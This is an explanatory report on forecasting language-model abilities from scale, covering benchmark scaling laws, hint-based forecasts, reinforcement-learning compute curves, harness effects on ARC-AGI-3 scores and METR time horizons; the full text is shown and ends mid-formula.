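The researchers tested five families of models on twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. That share fell to about 40% after the second step and lower still after the third. Using the Brier score, which had removed some apparent jumps in the earlier study, did not restore the correlation. These figures are for single questions, and a benchmark score can be steadier because it averages over hundreds or thousands of them.

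Small models can also do badly because their developers chose poor hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations would all fall outside that range 72% of the time at 4 million parameters and 27% of the time at 134 million.

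With only 4 combinations at each size, the researchers could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They were fitting a law for loss, but the same errors carry over to benchmark scores predicted from loss. Badly tuned small models can also make scale look more beneficial than it is.

### How often do scores follow a regular curve?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They called a task predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

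A task's scores can follow a regular trend in one study and an irregular one in another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but rose steadily in the second project's, which used more answer options for each question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. Gadre's models covered a wider range of losses and did show a trend. Lourie and colleagues left out one test of social situations because a version of the testing software had the wrong answers in its key.

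The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a text collection called RedPajama did better at a given loss than models trained on another called C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code. The 39% therefore describes one set of models, tasks and measuring choices, not the share of abilities that are unpredictable in principle. The researchers expect that better methods may remove some of the irregularity.

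A team at Apple got much more regular results by keeping the recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They left out the loss and related the score directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A / C^α

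Here A and α are positive constants, fitted separately for each benchmark, and Q is the score. On a multiple-choice test they first remove what guessing would earn:

Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 40% on four-option questions therefore counts as 0.2. The law closely resembles the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval.

The Apple team fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the team tested the more usual method of predicting loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Its average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law, because the second step magnified errors from the first. The two-step curves often fitted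 the smaller runs better than the direct law did, even though their forecasts were less accurate.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues excluded from their fits any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. When they trained a second set of models on web text alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance. The law is therefore useful when several models trained with the same recipe already do better than chance and the next one will have a few times their compute. Like OpenAI's law, it cannot forecast scores on a test that all of them fail.

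### Getting a signal from models that fail

One remedy is PassUntil, a method Shengding Hu and colleagues published in 2024, in which a model attempts the same problem until it succeeds. The number of attempts gives an estimate of its success rate, so a weak model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries no longer scores zero. The researchers reported predicting the code-writing performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05% before training it.

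A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 needs 10,000 attempts per problem on average to get one correct answer, and a model with a rate of one in a million needs a million. Repeated attempts also produce some correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random in that range would be right about once in a thousand tries. A success rate that low isn't good evidence that a model can do any of the mathematics.

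Krajewski and colleagues tried a version that needs less compute, using programming problems. They allowed k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The share of HumanEval problems solved followed a formula based on both compute and k. When fitted to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts, the formula predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 points.

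Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a smaller scale than models without fine-tuning, and more examples lower that scale further. The researchers fitted a law to this shift and extrapolated it to predict the scale at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed. In some cases, they could predict whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is a modest distance, since the two largest models in the Delphi ladder differ tenfold in compute.

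Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used about 100 already released models instead of training their own series of increasing size. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarise most of the models' scores. Within one family of models, these factors rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Scores on a harder test follow an S-shaped curve as these factors rise, and the researchers can fit one curve to models from many developers. They reported that GPT-4's results on simpler tests predicted how well it did as an agent.

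Pooling public models gives a forecaster more data points, but some of those models must already score above the floor on the target test. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that this is often not the case for the tests people most want to forecast, which may be too hard for most models or too expensive to run on many of them.

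### Reading a solution instead of writing one

In their own method, Patel and colleagues give the weak model an expert's solution instead of asking it to solve the problem, and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token. A model that can't find the solution may still assign a high probability to a crucial step when given the earlier steps. The researchers compute ten measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token was the most probable one and how widely the probabilities were spread. They then weight the tokens in eight ways, which gives 80 measures from a single pass through each solution.

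They used a combination of the 80 measures to rank 18 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters on hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. They chose the combination using some of the models and four tests, then checked it on two other tests. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of 0.36. The method also chose among 25 sets of pretraining text as well as direct tests of small models did, with roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute.

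A ranking helps a developer choose between two recipes, but it doesn't predict the winner's score. To predict scores, Patel and colleagues extended the measures along a training run. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, they predicted later accuracy with about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute alone. In the ranking experiment, the researchers used three strong language models as experts and kept their wrong solutions as well as their right ones. The method therefore works with imperfect experts, but it still needs a person or system that can do the task better than the models being tested.

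The most accurate network in the study by Hu and colleagues, which received separate token probabilities, can also forecast later scores in a single training run. Trained on 144 earlier runs, it uses a new model's scores from the first 20% of training to predict the rest with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves that start from the true loss. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 78%.

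Whether 2 points is a small error depends on how much the scores vary. The table compares three forecasts by their average error in percentage points. The first uses no data from the run and is always the average score from earlier runs.

| Test | Average of earlier runs | S-curve from true loss | Hu's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
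| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The predictor is excellent on HellaSwag but only slightly better than the crude average on BoolQ. Going from 20% to 100% of a run means training a model of the same size on five times as much text. Predicting the final score partway through helps a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but it is a different task from predicting the score of a larger model that nobody has started to train.

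### Giving weak models hints

A teacher who wants to compare two pupils who both fail a problem can show them the first line of the solution, then the second, and see how much help each one needs. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford turned this idea into a scaling law. They adjust the amount of help with a number H, which is zero for the ordinary test, and use three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model gets the first 30%.
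- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides some of its words at random. At H = 0.3 the model gets 30% of the words.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing a token, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. The program multiplies the teacher's logits by H and adds them to the weaker model's. H can go above 1, and at very high values the teacher in effect writes the answer.

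The researchers removed the final answers from the solutions used for truncation and masking so that models could not copy them. On GSM8K, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7% when it could see half the words of the solution. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints increased, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones given the same amount of help.

They then fitted one formula to all the models and all the hint levels:

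accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × s(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

- C is the logarithm, to base 10, of training compute or of the number of parameters.
- s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape.
- L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and F is the floor, the flat score that weak models get before they begin to improve.
- b₁ and b₂ set how much compute and hints help, and b₃ sets where the climb begins.

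The formula uses a weighted sum of compute and help, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Raising H by one unit has the same effect as b₂/b₁ tenfold increases in compute. The table shows this with invented constants (F = 0, L = 0, A = 1, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = 4.5 and b₃ = −35.5).

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 1/3 | H = 2/3 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% |
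| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 7.6% | 27% | 62% |
| 10²² | 7.6% | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 62% | 88% | 97% |

A developer who had trained only the first two models could see from their rows that raising H by 1/3 has the same effect as using ten times the compute. The model with 10²¹ FLOP scores 27% at H = 2/3, so a model with a hundred times as much compute should score 27% with no hint. This forecast depends on the same relationship holding at scales where the developer has trained no models.

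On Delphi, logit mixing gave the best results. The teacher was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the full solution in its prompt. When the researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, it predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, across a thousandfold increase in compute. An S-curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points. When the researchers repeated the hinted forecast with nine different sets of smaller models, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

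They also tested a two-step method that predicts the loss on the GSM8K solutions, then the score from that loss. When fitted only to the smaller Delphi models, its predictions missed by 16 to 24 points, because those models' near-zero scores left the second step almost unconstrained. Held had filled that gap with eleven stronger public models, but a developer training the world's strongest model would have no such models to use. Even with the public models, small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in the predicted score, because the largest Delphi model lies close to the steepest part of the curve relating loss to score.

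The researchers tested finished assistants from the Qwen and Gemma families on AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, and averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. When they used only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the largest one's score, the hinted forecast missed by 3 points, compared with 88 for the ordinary forecast. Across Delphi and these families, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

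The old median error of 21 points is easy to beat because it comes from curves that the data hardly constrained. The new median error of 4 points is still large relative to some scores. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model gets about 11% on the selected exam questions, so a 4-point error is more than a third of its score. With an error that size, we can predict that the model will do better than the smaller Qwen3 models, but not whether it will score 7% or 15%.

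A control experiment helps to explain why hints work. Suppose the testing program ignores the model with probability H and hands in the correct answer itself. A model with an ordinary score of a then gets

H + (1 − H) × a

and every model with a score of zero gets exactly H. The test has become easier, but it doesn't distinguish the weak models any better, and forecasts made this way were very poor. A useful hint has to bring out differences that the ordinary score hides. Repeated attempts do this to some extent. When the researchers used the number of attempts in place of H, they usually improved on the ordinary S-curve but did worse than with hints.

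### What the hinted forecasts depend on

Part of the accuracy on Delphi came from extra training runs. The original ladder had only one run for most scales. The Stanford team added runs with different random seeds, so every scale below 10²³ FLOP had three runs to average. With only the original runs, the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The largest model still has only one run, so its 25.9% may be partly luck.

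The choice of hint mattered almost as much. In forecasts beyond a tenfold increase in Delphi's compute, masking gave results that were much too low and truncation gave ones that were much too high. Their average was good because the errors cancelled, but they may not cancel on another ladder. Delphi's smaller models could also make little use of text in the prompt. Below 10²² FLOP, none got more than 12% of the problems right under truncation, even when the prompt included the whole solution except the answer.

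Logit mixing avoids that problem but needs a suitable teacher, preferably one that splits text into the same tokens as the weaker models. Most of the finished families had no suitable teacher from outside the family, so the researchers used one of the larger models in each. These teachers tended to write unnatural solutions that referred to the hint, and forecasts made with them were poor in the main tests. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the same value of H also helped small models more than large ones. When the teacher and the weaker model disagreed about the next token at H = 1, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model, but 37% with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose own preferences were stronger. The researchers found a correction for this after seeing the results and have tried it only on AIME.

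The need for worked solutions is a further limit. For Humanity's Last Exam, the team used 176 of the 2,500 questions. It dropped questions with images or multiple-choice answers, as well as any for which it couldn't get a correct solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than any it was forecasting. A company building the world's strongest model would have to rely more on human experts for solutions. Such a company would also be most interested in the questions that no existing model can answer, which the team's selection left out.

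Every target in the study was also a finished model whose score anyone could measure. OpenAI, by contrast, recorded its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. The largest Delphi model used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The hinted law covers a wide range of scale, but nobody has published a forecast based on it for a leading model that did not yet exist.

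Hints also have a more modest use, ranking weak models, which doesn't depend on extrapolation. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, using a single hinted attempt at each problem. The ranking was about as accurate as one based on five attempts without hints. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, ranking seven similarly weak models by average score and by whether any of 50 attempts succeeded gave almost unrelated orders. When scores are close to zero, there may be no single answer to which model is better, and a forecaster has to decide which kind of success matters.

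### Abilities that nobody has tested

All these methods need a set of problems and a way to mark them, and the most powerful also need solutions. They therefore can't forecast an ability nobody has thought of. Loss and the general factors behind benchmark scores can still indicate that the next model will be more capable overall, but not what new things it will be able to do.

The methods are more useful when someone suspects that future models may gain an ability current ones lack. A safety team worried about break-ins to computer networks could write a test that every current model fails, but ordinary scores would stay at zero until a model passed. With hints, the team could replay the first part of a successful break-in, let each model continue from there, and measure how much it must be given before it can finish. The Stanford researchers suggest this use for agents but did not try it.

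Hints could also save a great deal of money. The researchers estimate that one attempt at a simulated network attack designed by Britain's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. If the model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, each success would cost at least $3 million on average. Starting the model partway through is much cheaper, but it changes what the test measures, because the replayed steps include choosing a target and making a plan, which may be the hardest part. The team would need to try several starting points and check that the forecasts agreed.

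Researchers can study an unexpected ability after it appears if the developer has kept its earlier models. For example, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems after more than a year of failed attempts. These problems had no known solutions, so researchers could not have predicted the success by giving earlier models hints from a solution. Now that proofs exist, researchers could show the older models parts of the proofs and measure how close each model had been to solving the problems. The results might help forecast success on the next set of problems, provided that the next models solve them in a similar way.

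## How much do training methods and tools change what scale predicts?

A forecast from a model ladder assumes that the next model will be trained and run in the same way as the small ones. That was roughly true when pretraining took nearly all the compute. Developers can now increase the compute used for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, and for inference (running the finished model on each question). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes separate curves for all three. A forecast based on only one can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's o1 models showed in late 2024.

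### What changed with o1

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, concluded that o1 still relied on a fixed body of pretraining data, to which OpenAI had added many machine-written chains of reasoning.

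The improvement over GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, depended heavily on the subject. The table shows scores with one attempt per question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics (questions for experts) | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
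| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Elsewhere in the same announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME, but the gap is very large either way. MMLU had much less room for improvement than AIME. The new training did not improve everything. In a blind comparison, OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks.

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used during the test. In both, accuracy rises steadily with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders can see the shape of the curves but not how much compute they represent.

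Inference compute can go into longer reasoning or more attempts. When o1 answered each AIME question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose from 74% to 83%. It reached 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. A version with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. This extra computation adds to the cost of every new question, whereas training is a one-time cost.

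### Could anyone have forecast the gain?

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built in the old way, by scaling up pretraining, performed at least as well as its scale suggested. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, scored on or above the extended trend line. The comparison came after the model was finished, so it was not a prediction, but it suggests that pretraining was still producing the usual gains.

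The same line could not have predicted o1's score on AIME, because its axis does not include reinforcement-learning compute. A forecaster in early 2024 had some reason to expect an improvement. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better at arithmetic when they write out their steps, and training a model to do this well was an obvious thing to try. But no developer had published a curve for this kind of training, so the forecaster had little basis for predicting the size of the gain.

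OpenAI's own staff were better placed to make predictions, because they could extend their training curve once they had its first few points. But the model's ways of approaching problems sometimes surprised researchers who worked on o1 too, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with them.

### A better model from less compute

Each generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

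Epoch AI attributes this to a difference in returns between pretraining and post-training. Before reasoning models arrived, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, the pretraining cost falls from $200 million to $20 million while the post-training cost stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

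The saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total computation than developing GPT-4.5. Measuring scale by total research compute would therefore show no reversal.

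OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the spare compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. On this account, GPT-5 was small because of conditions in 2025, not because size had stopped helping. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once post-training made up a large share of total training compute.

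### Curves for reinforcement learning

Pretraining had well-tested scaling laws by 2022, but reinforcement learning had nothing comparable until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour.) They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

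R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

The ceiling depends on the recipe, so a recipe that is ahead early can fall behind later. The table shows two hypothetical recipes that both start at 20%, with B = 2.

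| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 50%, C_mid = 2,000 | Ceiling of 60%, C_mid = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 58% |
| 32,000 | 50% | 59% |

A developer who compared the two after 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the worse one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which training on larger batches of problems, or allowing longer answers, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. They also raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% by storing the numbers in the network's final layer more precisely, a change that had nothing to do with learning in the usual sense.

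For the best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a much larger model's run also held up to 45,000. Both forecasts used the early part of a run to predict the rest, over a two- to threefold increase in compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss over a 10,000-fold increase, without using any results from GPT-4's own run.

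The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so gains on them may not carry over to other benchmarks. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate on the test problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stagnated.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the forecasts on other benchmarks. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. They did the same with a mix of mathematics and programming problems. The forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average across all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

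They also compared the S-curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight when the compute axis is logarithmic. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted. A forecaster with only the early results could not have told how near the ceiling was. The same doubt applies to the straight-line gains that Meta reports for Muse Spark and that Microsoft AI (2026) reports, over many thousands of steps, for MAI-Thinking-1.

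### New abilities or more reliable ones?

How far reinforcement learning can go depends partly on whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after training by giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, training made a model's answers more reliable but less varied, so it did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given all 1,024 attempts.

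The original Qwen model rarely succeeded on a planning task called BoxNet. Training it on mathematics raised its success rate on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

The researchers also had a language model sort the solutions by strategy. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have used those strategies, and Cheng and colleagues prove that training can produce all of these patterns just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has.

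Forecasters can give a pretrained model many attempts at a problem to estimate early what its post-trained successor will do on the first attempt. This works if post-training mainly makes rare successes common. If post-training also lets the model solve problems that the pretrained model practically never solves, the estimate will miss them.

### Are the returns poor?

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. He compared OpenAI's two graphs for o1, each of which covers about a hundredfold increase in compute, judging by the marks on the unnumbered axes. Over that range, accuracy on AIME rises from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI graph is consistent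 with this, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that using 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as using 100 times as much pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, an equivalent step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

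Developers still got good value from reinforcement learning at first, because they had been spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much of it raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, or 5.5 times as much. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord concluded that further progress would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

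Ord's point about cost is hard to dispute. Epoch AI also thought that post-training compute could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year. The millionfold estimate is much shakier, because it multiplies several rough conversions and rests largely on one company's results on one mathematics contest. It implies that tripling pretraining is worth a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning, while Epoch AI thought scaling either by the same factor brought about the same benefit. They may disagree partly because Ord wanted the equivalent of a whole GPT generation, while Epoch AI was thinking of benchmarks on which reasoning helps.

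Ord's slope is also specific to the training recipes that OpenAI used in 2024 and early 2025. Khatri and colleagues raised a performance ceiling by changing the precision of some numbers. Their larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so better pretraining can make later training more productive. Ord believed that pretraining progress had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in February 2026.

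### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

If post-training varies so much, a forecaster might instead estimate the best score that anyone is likely to get from a given amount of pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, nearly all for models that anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of the post-trained models fall below at each level of pretraining compute. They left the top 2% above the curve so that a few outliers would not determine it.

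They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, between 2022 and March 2025. If the ceiling had not moved, about 2% of the newer models should have been above it. The table gives the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the training compute of GPT-3.

| Benchmark | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did it move over time? |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | Yes, upwards |
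| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% | Somewhat, early in the period |
| BBH (hard tasks from BIG-bench) | 70% | Hardly |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56% | Hardly |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Hardly |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 42% | Hardly |

Models released up to March 2026 also stayed mostly below the old ceilings, except in mathematics, where the best scores rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. The new methods therefore seem to have required a model that was already strong.

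The results fit the pattern of o1. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Pretraining compute is therefore a fair guide to what a model will know, but a weaker guide to how well a developer can later train it to solve problems.

A separate analysis looked at model size instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest models, the best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Developers now train small models on far more text, so a model of the same size probably took more compute to train than it once did. That would explain why the MMLU-Pro score rose even though the ceiling at a given amount of compute was stable.

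Zhang and colleagues found that the ceilings stayed in place over time, but they tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the ceilings can be used to forecast the abilities of larger models. Their compute measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, so some of the change they attribute to time may come from developers using more compute for it.

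### One model, two harnesses

Changing the software around a model can matter as much as changing its training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers, so a model that wins only after many unnecessary actions scores low.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

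The commonly quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness. They come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full set of scores is more informative.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

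At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness and cost about $17,000 to run instead of $26,000. Extra reasoning also helped more in the Standard harness, where the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, the score was close to perfect at every effort level. A curve relating score to inference compute therefore holds only for a particular harness.

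OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed a similar effect.

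Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's own coverage for making this comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain that a better harness for Astra can't explain.

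Which harness's score is more useful depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under equal conditions. The other harness is a better guide to what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

### What a forecast has to hold fixed

A forecast such as "ten times the compute will give this score" needs to specify which compute, training methods and harness it assumes. Better training methods can matter as much as more compute. After rebuilding its pretraining over nine months, Meta fitted a scaling law to small models and found that it could reach the same level as its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A forecaster who knew how much compute Meta would use, but didn't know about the rebuilding, would have underestimated the effective scale by a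 factor of more than ten.

Tests of an existing model have a similar weakness. Sol's parameters were the same in both of OpenAI's tests, but someone who saw only the first would have thought the model could barely play. People who test for dangerous abilities therefore need to try the best tools available and test again when better tools appear, even if the developer has not retrained the model.

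Later training doesn't always improve the abilities an earlier test measured. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Qwen and to Google's Gemma, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. A score from before post-training can therefore underestimate how well a model will later do at one task and overestimate how well it will do at another.

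## Do trends across model generations carry forward?

Compute, training methods and harnesses all change from one leading model to the next, and developers publish little about any of them. A forecaster can ignore these factors, plot each new model's result against its release date, and extend the line. The most common measures for this are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

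### How METR estimates a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it has no reliable times for a task, it usually asks an expert to estimate how long it would take. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

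METR fits a curve to each model's results, which Alexander Barry sets out in an analysis for METR (2026). It is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

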